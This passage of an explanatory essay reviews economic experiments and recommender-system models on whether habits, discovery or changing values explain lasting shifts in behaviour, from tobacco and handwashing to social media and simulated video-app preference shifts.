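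A more convincing remedy is to find something that changed people's past choices for reasons unrelated to their tastes. If a shop gives coupons for Brand A to randomly chosen customers, and they keep buying more of it than other customers after the coupons expire, lasting differences between people cannot explain the difference in purchases. Past prices can serve the same purpose if tastes did not affect them.

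### Tests that assume no formula for utility

Crawford (2009), in *Habits Revealed*, tests each household separately, so he doesn't need to know how households differ. He checks whether any well-behaved utility function could have produced the household's purchases, without assuming a specific formula such as the quadratic one.

In Crawford's simplest model with habits, utility depends on what a household buys this quarter and on how much tobacco it bought last quarter. For a household that plans well, the price of a pack must equal the value it puts on smoking the pack now minus the harm it expects from it next quarter. Nobody observes those two amounts, so Crawford's method searches for values that satisfy this condition in every quarter and also fit a single utility function. If no such values exist, the household's purchases are inconsistent with the model.

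Crawford applied the test to 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco, each observed for up to eight quarters between 1985 and 1997. Almost all the households' purchases were consistent with a model in which people never plan beyond the current quarter, but prices changed so little that almost any purchases would have been. He therefore also calculated each test's power, here the share of randomly generated purchases that it rejects.

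Demuynck and Verriest used the same survey to compare Crawford's short-lived habits with the stock in Becker and Murphy's theory, which fades gradually and never quite disappears. They studied 671 households that bought tobacco in all eight quarters. They scored each model using Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success, which is the pass rate minus the share of random purchases that would also pass. A score of zero means a model fits real households no better than it fits random behaviour. The table gives their results for households that can borrow freely, next to Crawford's results, for which the scores are calculated from his pass rates and power.

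| Model | Crawford: pass rate | Power | Score | Demuynck and Verriest: pass rate | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planning beyond the quarter | 97.2% | 3.9% | 0.011 | 91.8% | 9.4% | 0.012 |
| Planning, no habit | 4.6% | 96.9% | 0.015 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.000 |
| Habit lasting one quarter | 24.4% | 75.4% | −0.002 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 0.033 |
| Habit lasting two quarters | 91.3% | 20.2% | 0.115 | 94.0% | 4.3% | −0.017 |
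| Gradually fading stock | not tested | | | 52.6% | 62.4% | 0.150 |

The gradually fading stock does best in Demuynck and Verriest's comparison. About half of the households could have been following such a plan, compared with 38 percent of random purchases. Demuynck and Verriest considered only stocks that lose at least 70 percent of their value each quarter, though they say other ranges made little difference. They also had to estimate each household's initial stock, because the survey did not record earlier smoking.

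The short-lived habits are harder to rank. A two-quarter habit scores clearly better than a one-quarter habit in Crawford's sample, but slightly worse in Demuynck and Verriest's, mainly because they found much lower power for the same kind of test. Adding more habits soon makes the model almost impossible to refute. When Crawford allowed a two-quarter habit in tobacco and one-quarter habits in all thirteen other spending categories, only three households failed the test.

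These tests avoid some strong assumptions, but they still treat a household as one person who knows all future prices and interest rates and whose utility function stays the same for two years. A household that fails may have changed its tastes, or it may only have paid a different interest rate from the national average that Crawford used. He found that half of the households that failed the one-quarter test would pass if the interest rate were changed by about half a percentage point or less. He also points out that a household that passes may be consistent with several models that can't all be true.

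### The smallest change in taste

Adams and colleagues also study tobacco, but they leave out habits and look for changes in taste, whereas Crawford assumes that tastes are fixed and looks for habits. They use British household spending surveys from every second year between 1980 and 2000, citing evidence that smoking habits weaken within two years. If habits last longer than that, their method will count a fading habit as a change in taste.

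The "minimal taste change" is the smallest shift in tastes that fits a person's purchases. A result of zero means that fixed tastes could explain what the person bought, though their tastes may still have changed.

Adams and colleagues divided people aged between 25 and 35 in 1980 into those who left school at the minimum age and those who stayed on. Within each group, they compared light, moderate and heavy smokers, defined by the share of their budget spent on tobacco relative to others in the group. Each survey covered different people, so to treat the moderate smokers of 1980 and 2000 as the same people, they had to assume that nobody's rank within the group changed. If some heavy smokers gave up while some light smokers became heavy ones, they would misjudge whose tastes had changed.

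Rising tobacco prices alone could not explain the behaviour of any of the six groups. The virtual price of tobacco, which counts a weaker taste for tobacco as if it were a tax, rose more for people with more education. The difference between the education groups was statistically clear for light and moderate smokers but not for heavy smokers. When Adams and colleagues separated light drinkers from heavy drinkers, the difference remained clear only for moderate smokers who drank little. Tastes hardly changed among people who both smoked and drank heavily, whatever their education.

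Some of the apparent change in taste may not be genuine preference change. Adams and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of better-educated people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45 percent in 1984 to 83 percent in 1996. Among the less educated, it rose from 40 to 72 percent. The model does not separate beliefs from tastes, so new knowledge appears in it as a change in taste. Adams and colleagues suspect that the changes in belief and taste are linked but leave testing this to later work.

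### Brands of margarine and people who move

Brand choice is closer to video app use than smoking is, because the options are similar and switching is easy. In *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) studied household purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. Their model adds a fixed amount to the utility of the brand a household bought last, and allows tastes for each brand to vary across households in almost any way. Even after accounting for these differences in taste, they found that households were more likely to choose the brand they had bought last. When they shuffled the order of each household's purchases, the effect disappeared. If lasting differences between households had caused the effect, it would have remained, because those differences don't depend on the order of purchases.

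Dubé and his colleagues then considered three reasons why shoppers buy the same brand again. If shoppers are still learning which brand is good, the last purchase should matter less as they gain experience. If they are avoiding searching the shelves, it should matter less when a shop display draws attention to a brand. The researchers found neither pattern and concluded that the cause was loyalty, meaning that buying a brand makes it more attractive next time.

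This conclusion depends on assumptions about how learning and searching would show up in the records. Loyalty is also inferred only by ruling out those two explanations, and the term covers several things. A household would count as loyal if it had come to value a brand's flavour more, or if it bought the familiar tub to avoid making a decision. Stigler and Becker's account of habit explains the second case without any change in taste.

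Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, looked at much longer periods by studying Americans who had moved between states. A brand of packaged food can be far more popular in one part of the country than in another. Someone who moves faces the same shops, prices and advertisements as her new neighbours. If only these mattered, she would soon buy what they buy.

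When people moved to a new state, on average about 60 percent of the gap between the old state's buying patterns and the new state's closed immediately. More than half of the remaining gap was still there 20 years later. Suppose a coffee brand has 60 percent of the market in one state and 40 percent in another. People who move from the first to the second would buy it about 48 percent of the time soon after moving, and more than 44 percent of the time two decades later. Bronnenberg and his colleagues estimate that preferences formed by past experience account for 40 percent of the geographic variation in brands' market shares.

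The comparison assumes that migrants used to buy the same brands as the people who stayed behind. If people tended to move to places whose brands they already liked, some of the immediate change would reflect their earlier tastes rather than their new surroundings. The slow part of the change is harder to explain this way, because migrants and their neighbours have the same brands available and still choose differently, so something from the migrants' past must still affect what they buy. Bronnenberg and his colleagues call it a brand preference but model it as a stock built up by past consumption, so Becker could accept their results without giving up the assumption of fixed tastes.

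A video app could similarly compare viewers who now get identical feeds but had different ones last year. If those who used to get more jazz still watched more of it, their old feed could have had a lasting effect on what they watch, or they could have been shown more jazz because they already liked it. To rule out the second explanation, the app would need to have assigned last year's feeds at random.

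## Experiments that change behaviour for a time and then stop

Suppose a video app picks half of its users at random, pays them to watch jazz every evening for a month, and then stops paying. If the paid users still watch more jazz than the others a year later, their earlier tastes can't explain the difference. Economists have run similar experiments with soap, phones and foreign news. They pay people to do an activity, supply it or restrict it, then end the intervention and measure how much of the change in behaviour remains.

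A lasting difference shows that past behaviour affects present behaviour, but it doesn't show whether this happens through discovery, skill, habit or a change in values. The paid users may also have bought better speakers. In *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction*, Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2017) point out that economists usually treat any lasting effect of a temporary programme as a habit, although new equipment and knowledge can have lasting effects too. They designed a handwashing experiment to tell these apart.

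### Handwashing in rural India

Nearly every household in the West Bengal sample owned soap, and 79 percent of interviewees mentioned without prompting that it removes germs. Only 14 percent said they used it before eating. Asked why not, 57 percent of households said they did not have the habit. Alfred Marshall had mentioned cleanliness, along with good music, as something people want more of the more they have.

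Hussam and colleagues describe the habit with a stock that grows when a person washes and fades when she doesn't:

*k*ₜ = γ*k*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ₋₁.

Here *w* is 1 on a day when she washes with soap and 0 otherwise, and γ is the share of the stock that survives from one day to the next. Her desire to wash today is σ*k*ₜ − *x*ₜ, where σ is the strength of the habit and *x* is the bother of washing. Let γ be one half, σ be 1 and *x* be 1.5. A woman who has never used soap has a desire of −1.5, so she doesn't wash. If a charity gives her a reward worth 2 each day she washes, her desire rises to 0.5 and she washes. After three days of rewards her stock is 1.75 and her desire without a reward is 0.25, so she keeps washing when the rewards end. After only one day her stock is 1 and her desire without a reward is −0.5, so she stops.

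This woman thinks only about today. If she planned ahead, as people do in Becker and Murphy's theory, and knew the rewards were coming, she would start washing before they began.

The experiment covered 2,943 households in 105 villages. Every household heard a short talk about soap, and some received a wall-mounted dispenser with a hidden sensor that recorded the time of every press. The researchers divided the households with dispensers into six groups.

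| Group | First two months | Following months |
|---|---|---|
| Dispenser only | No reports | No reports |
| Surprise reports | No reports | Reports every two weeks |
| Announced reports | No reports, but a known start date | Reports every two weeks |
| Tickets | One ticket a day | One ticket a day |
| Surprise increase | One ticket a day | Three tickets a day |
| Announced increase | One ticket a day, and a known date for the increase | Three tickets a day |

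For the reports, a surveyor told the household how often it had washed and marked the days on a calendar. A household earned its ticket by using the dispenser around dinnertime, and could trade tickets for household goods and things for the children. Households in the announced groups learned the date about six weeks ahead. The researchers chose these households by lottery and told everyone about the lottery beforehand, so that nobody would take winning as a sign that washing mattered more than they had thought.

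Both schemes increased soap use while they lasted. Science News' *Small bribes may help people build healthy handwashing habits* reports that households with only a dispenser used soap at dinnertime 36 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for households with reports and 62 percent for those earning tickets. The researchers then ended the schemes and told the households that the sensors were off, though they were still recording. Soap use fell sharply. The American Economic Association reports that households that had earned tickets kept washing more than the dispenser-only group for several months, but eventually fell to the same level. When winter returned, the former ticket households washed nearly twice as much as the dispenser-only group.

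A fading stock cannot by itself explain what happened that winter. Once two groups have washed equally often for a while, their stocks are almost equal, so cold weather should affect both alike. Some other difference between the groups, one that doesn't fade in this way, must have lasted through the months in between. Reshmaan Hussam suggested to Science News that sniffling children remind parents to use the soap. If so, one group of parents still associated colds with soap, an association the other group had never formed, and this is closer to memory than to the stock in the model.

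The announced groups directly test whether people look ahead. Before any reports began, households that expected them washed 39 percent more than households that did not, and the gap widened as the date approached. Both groups had the same dispenser and had heard the same talk, and they differed only in what they knew about the future, so new equipment or new knowledge about soap can't explain the gap. Announcing that tickets would triple had no such effect, but households had little to prepare for, since the increase raised washing by only about 5 percentage points once it took effect. In the published version, *Rational Habit Formation* (2022), Hussam and colleagues still concluded that people are rational about this habit.

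Reminders may explain some of the rise in washing before the start date, because the researchers circled the date on the family calendar, put it on a sticker on the dispenser and repeated it at every visit. Households awaiting more tickets had the same sticker and did not respond, which counts against this explanation, although their tickets may already have reminded them to wash. It is also odd that the prospect of the reports seems to have raised washing more than the reports themselves, which raised it by 21 to 23 percent. In the cigarette estimates, by contrast, a temporary price rise had less than a quarter as much effect in the period before it as while it lasted. The effects of the prospect and of the reports were measured in different months, but the comparison suggests that preparing for the future was not the only reason people washed more. Perhaps some households suspected that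 the sensor was already on.

Hussam and colleagues also checked whether parents had simply learned that soap keeps children healthy, and found that households whose children's health had improved more did not wash more. While the rewards lasted, households with tickets used the dispenser about 1.7 more times a day than those without, and nearly all of the increase came around dinnertime. If the scheme had given people a general liking for clean hands, they would probably have washed more at other times too. As with cigarette taxes, though, the households that prepared may have foreseen a change in their tastes.

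### Paying people to use their phones less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a similar experiment, run in 2020, on social media use, which is much closer to watching a video feed. It involved about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 and covered six major platforms. In one part, the researchers offered a temporary bonus, announced in advance, for using social media less. In the other, they let people limit their own future screen time.

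People who had earned the bonus kept using social media less after it ended, and Allcott and colleagues conclude that social media are habit-forming. Learning about the product is a less likely explanation here than in experiments that pay people to try something new, because a participant who has used Instagram for years probably already knows what it is like. But she might discover that she enjoys her evenings without it, and that could keep her use low even if she had no habit to break.

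The limits help show whether people have self-control problems or follow a consistent plan, which was hard to determine from the cigarette studies. Participants who could set limits cut their use substantially. This is hard to reconcile with Becker and Murphy's original model, because a consistent planner gains nothing from a limit.

Announcing the bonus in advance also tested foresight, as announcing a cigarette tax does. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people are inattentive to habit formation and partly unaware of their self-control problems. Households in West Bengal seemed to prepare for a future change, but surveyors had kept reminding them of the date. People may plan around a habit when someone draws their attention to it and otherwise ignore it. The phone experiment is the better guide to how people use a video app.

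To estimate how much these problems matter, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of habit and self-control to their results. According to the model, self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, so a person who spends 100 minutes a day would spend 69 without them. In a policy brief for Brookings, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the share at about a third and explain that habit makes self-control problems worse over time. Suppose temptation adds 20 minutes to a person's daily use, and each extra minute this month adds a third of a minute next month. Her excess then grows from 20 minutes towards 20 / (1 − 1/3), or 30 minutes, 10 of which come from the habit that temptation created.

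The 31 percent figure depends on a model built from habit and self-control. If a few weeks with less social media changed what some people valued, the change would be estimated as habit. The figure also doesn't measure the effect of platform design. Allcott and colleagues mention *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a March 2026 decision that held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. But their experiment varied only payments and limits, so it can't show how much less people would use a plainer app.

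### Foreign news for Chinese students

With soap and phones, the activity was already within easy reach. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, changed what people could reach. They gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. (A Stanford summary, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, gives the number of students as 1,400, while Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* gives 1,800.)

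Free access alone, which was almost purely a change in exposure, had little effect on whether students sought out politically sensitive information. Censorship was therefore not the only thing keeping these students from foreign news, and most of them seem not to have wanted it enough to look for it.

Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. The figures here come from a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship. Students earned about 2.50 dollars for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The quizzes stopped after four months. From then on, students who had taken part spent 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than students who had only had access. This is about three hours a year, so the lasting effect was small on average. By the end of the experiment, 23 percent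 of the newly exposed students were paying 4.50 dollars a month to keep their access.

Both groups of students could access the same websites, so the lasting difference between them must lie in the students. Chen and Yang conclude that demand for this kind of news is "not permanently low". That conclusion holds whether demand rose because the students discovered something they already had a taste for or because their tastes changed.

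The study's surveys found that students who read foreign news came to know more about current events. They also became, according to the American Economic Association's account of the study, more pessimistic about the economy and more sceptical of the government, and more of them planned to leave China. These results make a change of belief a strong candidate for explaining their behaviour. A student who has learned that domestic newspapers leave things out has a new reason to read foreign ones, even if she cares as much as before about being well informed. David Yang's advice that someone needs "to tell people where to look" also points to information as the explanation.

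The surveys still can't show whether the students' preferences changed, because the quizzes changed reading, knowledge and attitudes together. A student might read more because she distrusts the government, or distrust it because she reads more, or do both because she has started to care about politics. Researchers could have told another group of students what the foreign sites contained without paying them to read anything. If that group had then read as much as the quiz-takers, information alone would have been enough to explain the increase in reading.

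### Discovering tastes one already had

If the students in Chen and Yang's experiment had wanted foreign news all along, it is puzzling that they didn't find this out for themselves when access was free. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018) argue in *Preference Discovery* that trying something new always means giving up something else, so even a perfectly rational person will leave some of her own tastes undiscovered.

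Researchers can't check this directly with jazz or newspapers, because nobody knows a person's true tastes in advance. Delaney and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the tastes themselves. Their 646 online participants played a game in which they bought bread and ten imaginary fruits for points, which were converted into real money. Each fruit had a fixed value for each player, between 50 and 80 points. Bread was always available and always worth 65. Players began with only a rough guess at each fruit's value. In every round they had a small budget and a random selection of fruits to choose from, and a player learned a fruit's true value once she had bought a whole unit of it.

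Suppose bread is worth 65 points and a player thinks a fruit is equally likely to be worth 50 or 74. The fruit is worth 62 on average, so she expects to lose 3 points by trying it instead of bread. If it turns out to be worth 74, she gains 9 points each time she meets it again, so each later meeting is worth 4.5 points to her on average. If the fruit turns up in a quarter of all rounds, trying it makes sense with three rounds left after this one, but not with two. If she is offered a bonus of 4 points to try the fruit once, she accepts even in the second-to-last round. Across many such players, half will find that they prefer the fruit and will choose it without a bonus whenever they can. The temporary bonus therefore has a lasting effect, although nobody's tastes have changed.

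In the experiment, players tried most of the fruits but often missed some. Of those who played 20 rounds, only half had tried everything by the end, though nearly every fruit had been on offer to them. Their choices had still settled, with 97 percent trying nothing new in the last round. About a third had tried everything that looked better than bread but had missed a fruit that really was better. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), Delaney and colleagues argue more generally that people's choices eventually become stable, but not necessarily at their true preferences. Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, in which practice makes choices consistent, needs this correction because a person whose choices have become consistent may still not know what she likes.

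The players' starting guesses were right on average, but after 20 rounds their beliefs were about 2 points too low. Players soon buy the fruits they overrate and learn their true value, but they avoid the ones they underrate, so those mistakes persist. If people underrate jazz in the same way and an app pays them to try it, many will keep listening because they discover they like it, and the app's makers could easily mistake this for a new taste.

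Some changes of choice in the experiment were not discoveries. In the last round, when players had nothing to gain from trying something new, about a third still failed to pick the bundle that was best by their own current beliefs. Real tastes are also harder to learn. One purchase in the experiment revealed a fruit's exact value, but a person may need many evenings to find out whether she likes jazz, and by then she may also have trained her ear. Because the researchers fixed the tastes in advance, their experiment shows what discovery looks like but not how much of people's behaviour outside the laboratory is explained by discovery.

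### Measuring preferences before and after

The studies so far infer preferences from the activity that the researchers encouraged. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for preference stability in a state dependent world*, measured preferences separately, with games unrelated to the programme they were studying. They set out to test Stigler and Becker's framework.

The programme was a six-month course in stitching and tailoring for women in the slums of New Delhi, and a public lottery decided who could take it. Dasgupta and colleagues tested 121 applicants in 2010, before the lottery, and again in 2011, five months after the course ended. Eighty-two of the women had received training and 39 had not. An earlier evaluation had found that the course raised monthly income by 150 percent relative to the women who missed out.

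In one game, each woman had 50 rupees and could invest any part of it. Half the time the investment paid back four times the stake, and half the time it paid nothing. If she invested *L* rupees, her risk aversion was

ρ = ln 3 / ln[(50 + 3*L*) / (50 − *L*)].

A cautious woman who invested 10 rupees has a ρ of about 1.6, and a bolder one who invested 25 has a ρ of about 0.7. In the other game, the women had one minute to fill small bags with beans. They could take 4 rupees for each bag, or compete for 16 rupees a bag and get nothing if a randomly chosen opponent filled more. Before starting, they guessed how many bags they would fill and how they would rank.

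Average risk aversion and willingness to compete hardly changed between the two years in either group, but confidence did. In 2010 the women expected to fill almost three times as many bags as they managed, and a year later a little over twice as many. Trained and untrained women both became more realistic, so the change probably came from remembering the first game. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that risk aversion and willingness to compete are stable, while confidence depends on experience.

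The trained women's choices could hardly have counted against Stigler and Becker in this test. Dasgupta and colleagues reason that new opportunities would explain any change in those choices, and that no change would mean stable tastes. Only a change among the 39 untrained women would have counted against the theory. Their average risk aversion rose by 0.09 from 0.79, but the group was so small that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which would be half the original level.

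Comparing the two groups is more informative, because the lottery made them alike to begin with. This comparison shows no clear effect of the training on any measure, though it too could have missed a moderate effect.

Stigler and Becker also held that tastes are the same for everyone, but the women's choices here differed widely. Dasgupta and colleagues' formal test of this claim is too strict to be of much use, because almost any group would fail it. It requires more than 90 percent of the women to lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of the average, and the standard deviation itself measures how much the women differ. A defender of Stigler and Becker could also argue that people's willingness to gamble with rupees depends on their circumstances and is not a taste for commodities.

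Delaney and colleagues cite this study as an example of stable results that don't show that people have discovered their tastes. Its method is still worth copying. A video app could ask users, away from the feed, to choose between fixed recordings of jazz and football before it changed anything and again long after the change had ended. This would provide the "before" measurement that search records usually lack.

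### Telling the explanations apart

Varying how long the app pays people in the jazz experiment would help distinguish discovering a taste from slowly building up consumption capital. One fair hearing may be enough for someone to discover that she likes a pianist, but training an ear or forming a habit takes many evenings. Suppose the app paid one group for a single evening and another for thirty. If the thirty-evening group listened far more a year later, that would count against discovery on first hearing. Slowly growing consumption capital would be a poor explanation if both groups listened equally often and more than unpaid users did.

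A break from the activity similarly helps to separate discovery from skill and habit, because skills and habits fade, while a person who has found out that she likes something usually remembers it. Looking at individual users as well as the average also helps, since discovery should make their listening diverge, while a habit should shift most of them in the same direction. The app would need to show paid and unpaid users the same feed once the payments stopped, because a recommender trained on a month of paid use would keep offering jazz.

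No comparison of this kind identifies a change in values directly, because nobody has a theory of how fast such a change must happen or whether it must last, so it could follow any of these patterns. But the app can check each rival explanation separately. It could ask users to pick out the tune beneath a solo, ask what they expected jazz to be like before they heard it, and track their choices after several months without any. Suppose the paid users were no better at hearing the tune than the unpaid ones, had accurately predicted what jazz would be like, and still chose it after the break. Someone who believed in fixed tastes would then have to name another kind of capital that the payments had built, and explain how to measure it.

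## Models in which recommenders shift preferences

Economists ran experiments with soap and phones, but computer scientists who study recommenders have mostly worked with models. They assume a rule for how each recommendation changes a user's preferences, then calculate what happens as the recommender continues to learn from the changing user. This approach took shape in a handful of papers from 2021 and 2022. The results show how a recommender would affect people whose preferences followed the assumed rule, but they don't establish whether anyone's preferences actually follow it.

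Most of these models represent users and items as lists of numbers. A video's list might record how much jazz and how much football it contains, and a user's list how much she likes each. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results to get her score for the video. If she has 0.6 for jazz and 0.8 for football, her score for a pure jazz video is 0.6.

### Preferences that amplify themselves

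Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, model a recommender that estimates a user's score *s* for each item and predicts that she will like it with probability σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). They assume that the true probability is always a little more extreme:

π = σ(*s*) + γ · α · *r*(*s*), where *r*(*s*) = 2.33 · *s* · e^(−*s*²).

Here γ measures how easily the user is influenced, and α is a scaling factor that keeps π between 0 and 1. The drift function *r* is positive for items with positive scores and negative for items with negative scores. Its magnitude shrinks at extreme scores, on the assumption that people with firm opinions hardly change them.

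Suppose γ is 0.5 and the recommender gives a jazz video a score of 0.5. It predicts a 62 percent chance that the viewer will like the video, but the true chance is 79 percent. Her clicks lead the recommender to raise the video's score. By the time it predicts 79 percent, the true chance has risen to 85 percent, so it raises the score again.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, this process has only one resting point, where the recommender has no information about what the user likes. From any other starting point, the estimates keep getting stronger, however fast or slowly the recommender learns. In their simulations, the chance of a user liking an item moved towards 0 or 1. Some simulations used real film and song ratings, but only as starting points, and the drift still came from *r*. Since *r* makes users like every positively scored item more than predicted,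 amplification is nearly an assumption of the model.

The formula also defines what the user really likes in terms of the recommender's estimates about her. If two apps had different estimates for the same viewer, she would have two different true chances of liking the same video. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) objects that this may get cause and effect wrong, since estimates should influence a user only through what the recommender shows her.

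Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommender, with about 37,000 users in each of two groups. Videos with borderline nudity had made up, on average, more than a quarter of what these users saw in a week. For one group, the researchers cut the scores of such videos to a tenth. Users in that group saw fewer of the videos and interacted up to 2 percent more with content overall. The researchers did not measure preferences, and the result would make sense if many of these users had never liked the videos.

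### Recovering a preference that observation changes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a rule in which the user's own liking drives the change. If *p* is her list of preferences and *q* is the list for the video she has just watched, her new preferences are

*p* + η(*p* · *q*)*q*, rescaled to length one.

The product *p* · *q* is her score for the video, and η sets the size of the step. Her preferences move towards videos she likes and away from videos she dislikes. Suppose η is 0.5 and she starts with 0.6 for jazz and 0.8 for football. A jazz video adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to her jazz number, and after rescaling she has 0.75 for jazz and 0.66 for football. If the app shows her only jazz, she ends up caring only about jazz. If she had started at −0.6 for jazz, she would have ended up hating it.

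In Dean and Morgenstern's model, getting high ratings is almost trivially easy, since a recommender can find anything the user mildly likes and repeat it. They think a better goal is to recommend things she enjoys that leave her preferences roughly unchanged. They show how to do this by drawing videos at random from a mixture whose effects on her preferences cancel out. But this method requires knowing her initial preferences, and the recommender can only learn them by showing her videos, which changes them.

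Dean and Morgenstern prove that this problem is solvable in principle. If the videos she has rated differ from one another in as many ways as there are numbers in her list, then any two starting points that are close together would have produced different ratings. In the example, she rates the jazz video 0.6. The squares of the numbers in her list sum to one, so her football number must be 0.8 or −0.8. She then rates a football video 0.66, which shows that the sign is positive. Taking that rating at face value would underestimate how much she liked football at the start, but a recommender that has the rule can undo the effect of the jazz video and recover 0.8. The proof assumes that the recommender has the rule, the step size and every video's list, and that ratings contain no noise. They leave estimation from noisy ratings to future work.

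The assumption about the rule matters a great deal. If the app keeps alternating between jazz and football, the viewer's ratings will keep alternating between 0.60 and 0.66, because each football video undoes the effect of the jazz video before it. A viewer with fixed tastes of 0.60 for jazz and 0.66 for football would give the same ratings. The model excludes this second viewer only because her list has a length of about 0.9, and Dean and Morgenstern chose length one for simplicity. Two jazz videos in a row would distinguish the two viewers, since the first would rate them 0.60 and 0.75 and the second would rate both 0.60. However, a viewer whose ear for jazz was improving could also rate the second video higher.

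### Three rules from psychology

Curmei and colleagues argue that modellers should take their rules from psychology instead of inventing them. They write down three. Under mere exposure, people come to like whatever they meet often. Under operant conditioning, they like something more after a pleasant surprise and less after an unpleasant one. Under hedonic adaptation, their liking drifts back to a personal baseline. In the simplest case, with one number for jazz, the rules for the change in a user's taste π are:

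- mere exposure: γ(*v* − π)
- conditioning: γ|*S*|(±*v* − π), with plus for a pleasant surprise and minus for an unpleasant one
- adaptation: γ(*b* − π)

Here *v* is the video's jazz number, *S* is the size of the surprise compared with the viewer's recent ratings, *b* is her baseline and γ is the speed of change. The table shows how one jazz video affects a viewer whose taste for jazz is 0.2, if *v* is 1, *S* is 0.5, *b* is −0.4 and γ is 0.1.

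| Rule | New taste for jazz | Behaviour in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | 0.28 | Follows whatever the recommender shows |
| Conditioning, pleasant surprise | 0.24 | Swings between enthusiasm and boredom |
| Conditioning, unpleasant surprise | 0.14 | Swings between enthusiasm and boredom |
| Adaptation | 0.14 | Returns to the baseline whatever the recommender shows |

A long record, unlike a single observation, could show whether a viewer is disappointed or returning to her baseline. The swings under conditioning arise because each good video raises the viewer's expectations until good videos no longer surprise her. A slight disappointment then lowers her liking, and because her expectations adjust more slowly than her ratings, further disappointments follow.

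Psychology experiments have found that exposure changes how much people like things, but in settings quite different from a video feed. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, people rated the proportions of invented products, such as a smoke filter, 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale for each additional time they had seen them. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03 points. In another experiment, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. A modeller can therefore find support for assuming either that liking rises with exposure or that it falls.

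Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their models on platform data. They know of no psychological evidence for the swings that their conditioning rule produces, and suggest that the rule may be wrong. They also built a recommender that keeps pushing users' preferences further in the direction they last moved. When users' preferences followed the mere-exposure effect, it beat a standard recommender on both engagement and the variety of what users watched. A platform that tracked only those two measures would see an improvement but could not tell that it came from shifting users' preferences.

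### Estimating a shift before it happens

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to use logs to learn how users' preferences change, instead of assuming a rule. They want a platform to be able to predict, before launching a new recommender, how it would shift their preferences.

The researchers start from records of which videos the app offered each user and which ones she chose. A neural network estimates a user's present preferences from her history. A choice model then turns those preferences into a probability for each video on offer, and training adjusts the network until the probabilities match what users chose next. To predict the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it pick some videos, have the trained model simulate the user's choice, add that choice to her history and repeat. Because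 the records include the videos offered as well as those chosen, the method can separate a change in the user from a change in what the app showed her, which a count of jazz views could not do.

The researchers have to assume the choice model. They use a logit model, in which the log-odds of choosing jazz over football (the logarithm of the probability of jazz divided by the probability of football) are

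β(*u*_jazz − *u*_football).

Here the *u*s are the values the user places on the two videos, and β measures how consistently she chooses the one she values more. Log-odds of 2 could mean a difference in value of 2 and a β of 1, or a difference of 1 and a β of 2. If the user's choices become more lopsided, her preferences may have grown stronger or she may have become more decisive, and the choices alone do not show which.

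A predicted shift also needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use two, the user's original preferences and the "natural" preferences she would have developed if the app had shown her videos at random. They value the videos she chooses under the new recommender by her new preferences and by each baseline. If those videos are worth 8 by her new preferences, 3 by her original ones and 5 by her natural ones, the shift is 5 against the first baseline and 3 against the second. A large shift deserves a closer look, but whether it is bad is a separate question about welfare. Carroll and colleagues say that a recommender should not try to freeze people's preferences.

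The random baseline is not neutral in Curmei and colleagues' simulations of mere exposure, where a random feed pulled users towards having no strong preferences. If people respond the same way, a recommender that left a jazz lover's taste intact would count as having shifted it, because a random feed would have weakened that taste.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because only then could they check the estimates against the truth. The simulated users follow a theory in which people choose convenient preferences, trading off what they like now against what they expect to be able to enjoy. The researchers also made users more predictable in some regions of preference space than in others, so a recommender could gain by moving users to the more predictable regions. They acknowledge that they chose this setup deliberately and that real platforms may differ.

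The table gives the average total value of what users chose under three recommenders. The first considers only the next choice, the second plans ahead to maximize long-term engagement, and the third plans ahead but gives equal weight to all three columns.

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By original preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
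| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that plans ahead gets the most engagement, but it does so with videos that users would have found worthless or worse under either baseline. The third recommender was trained on the baselines, so, as expected, it does far better on them. It gets about 30 percent less engagement than the second.

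These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which no platform could see. When Carroll and colleagues used preferences estimated from logs, the recommenders still ranked in the right order, but the estimates overrated the one that causes the largest shift. Its score by natural preferences was 2.05 instead of −1.09, so a platform could have concluded that users would still have liked what they were watching.

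In listing the method's limits, Carroll and colleagues note that they use "preference" to mean whatever drives a user's choices at that moment. A trained ear, a habit and a new belief about jazz would all count as preferences. They also write that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind happens in practice.

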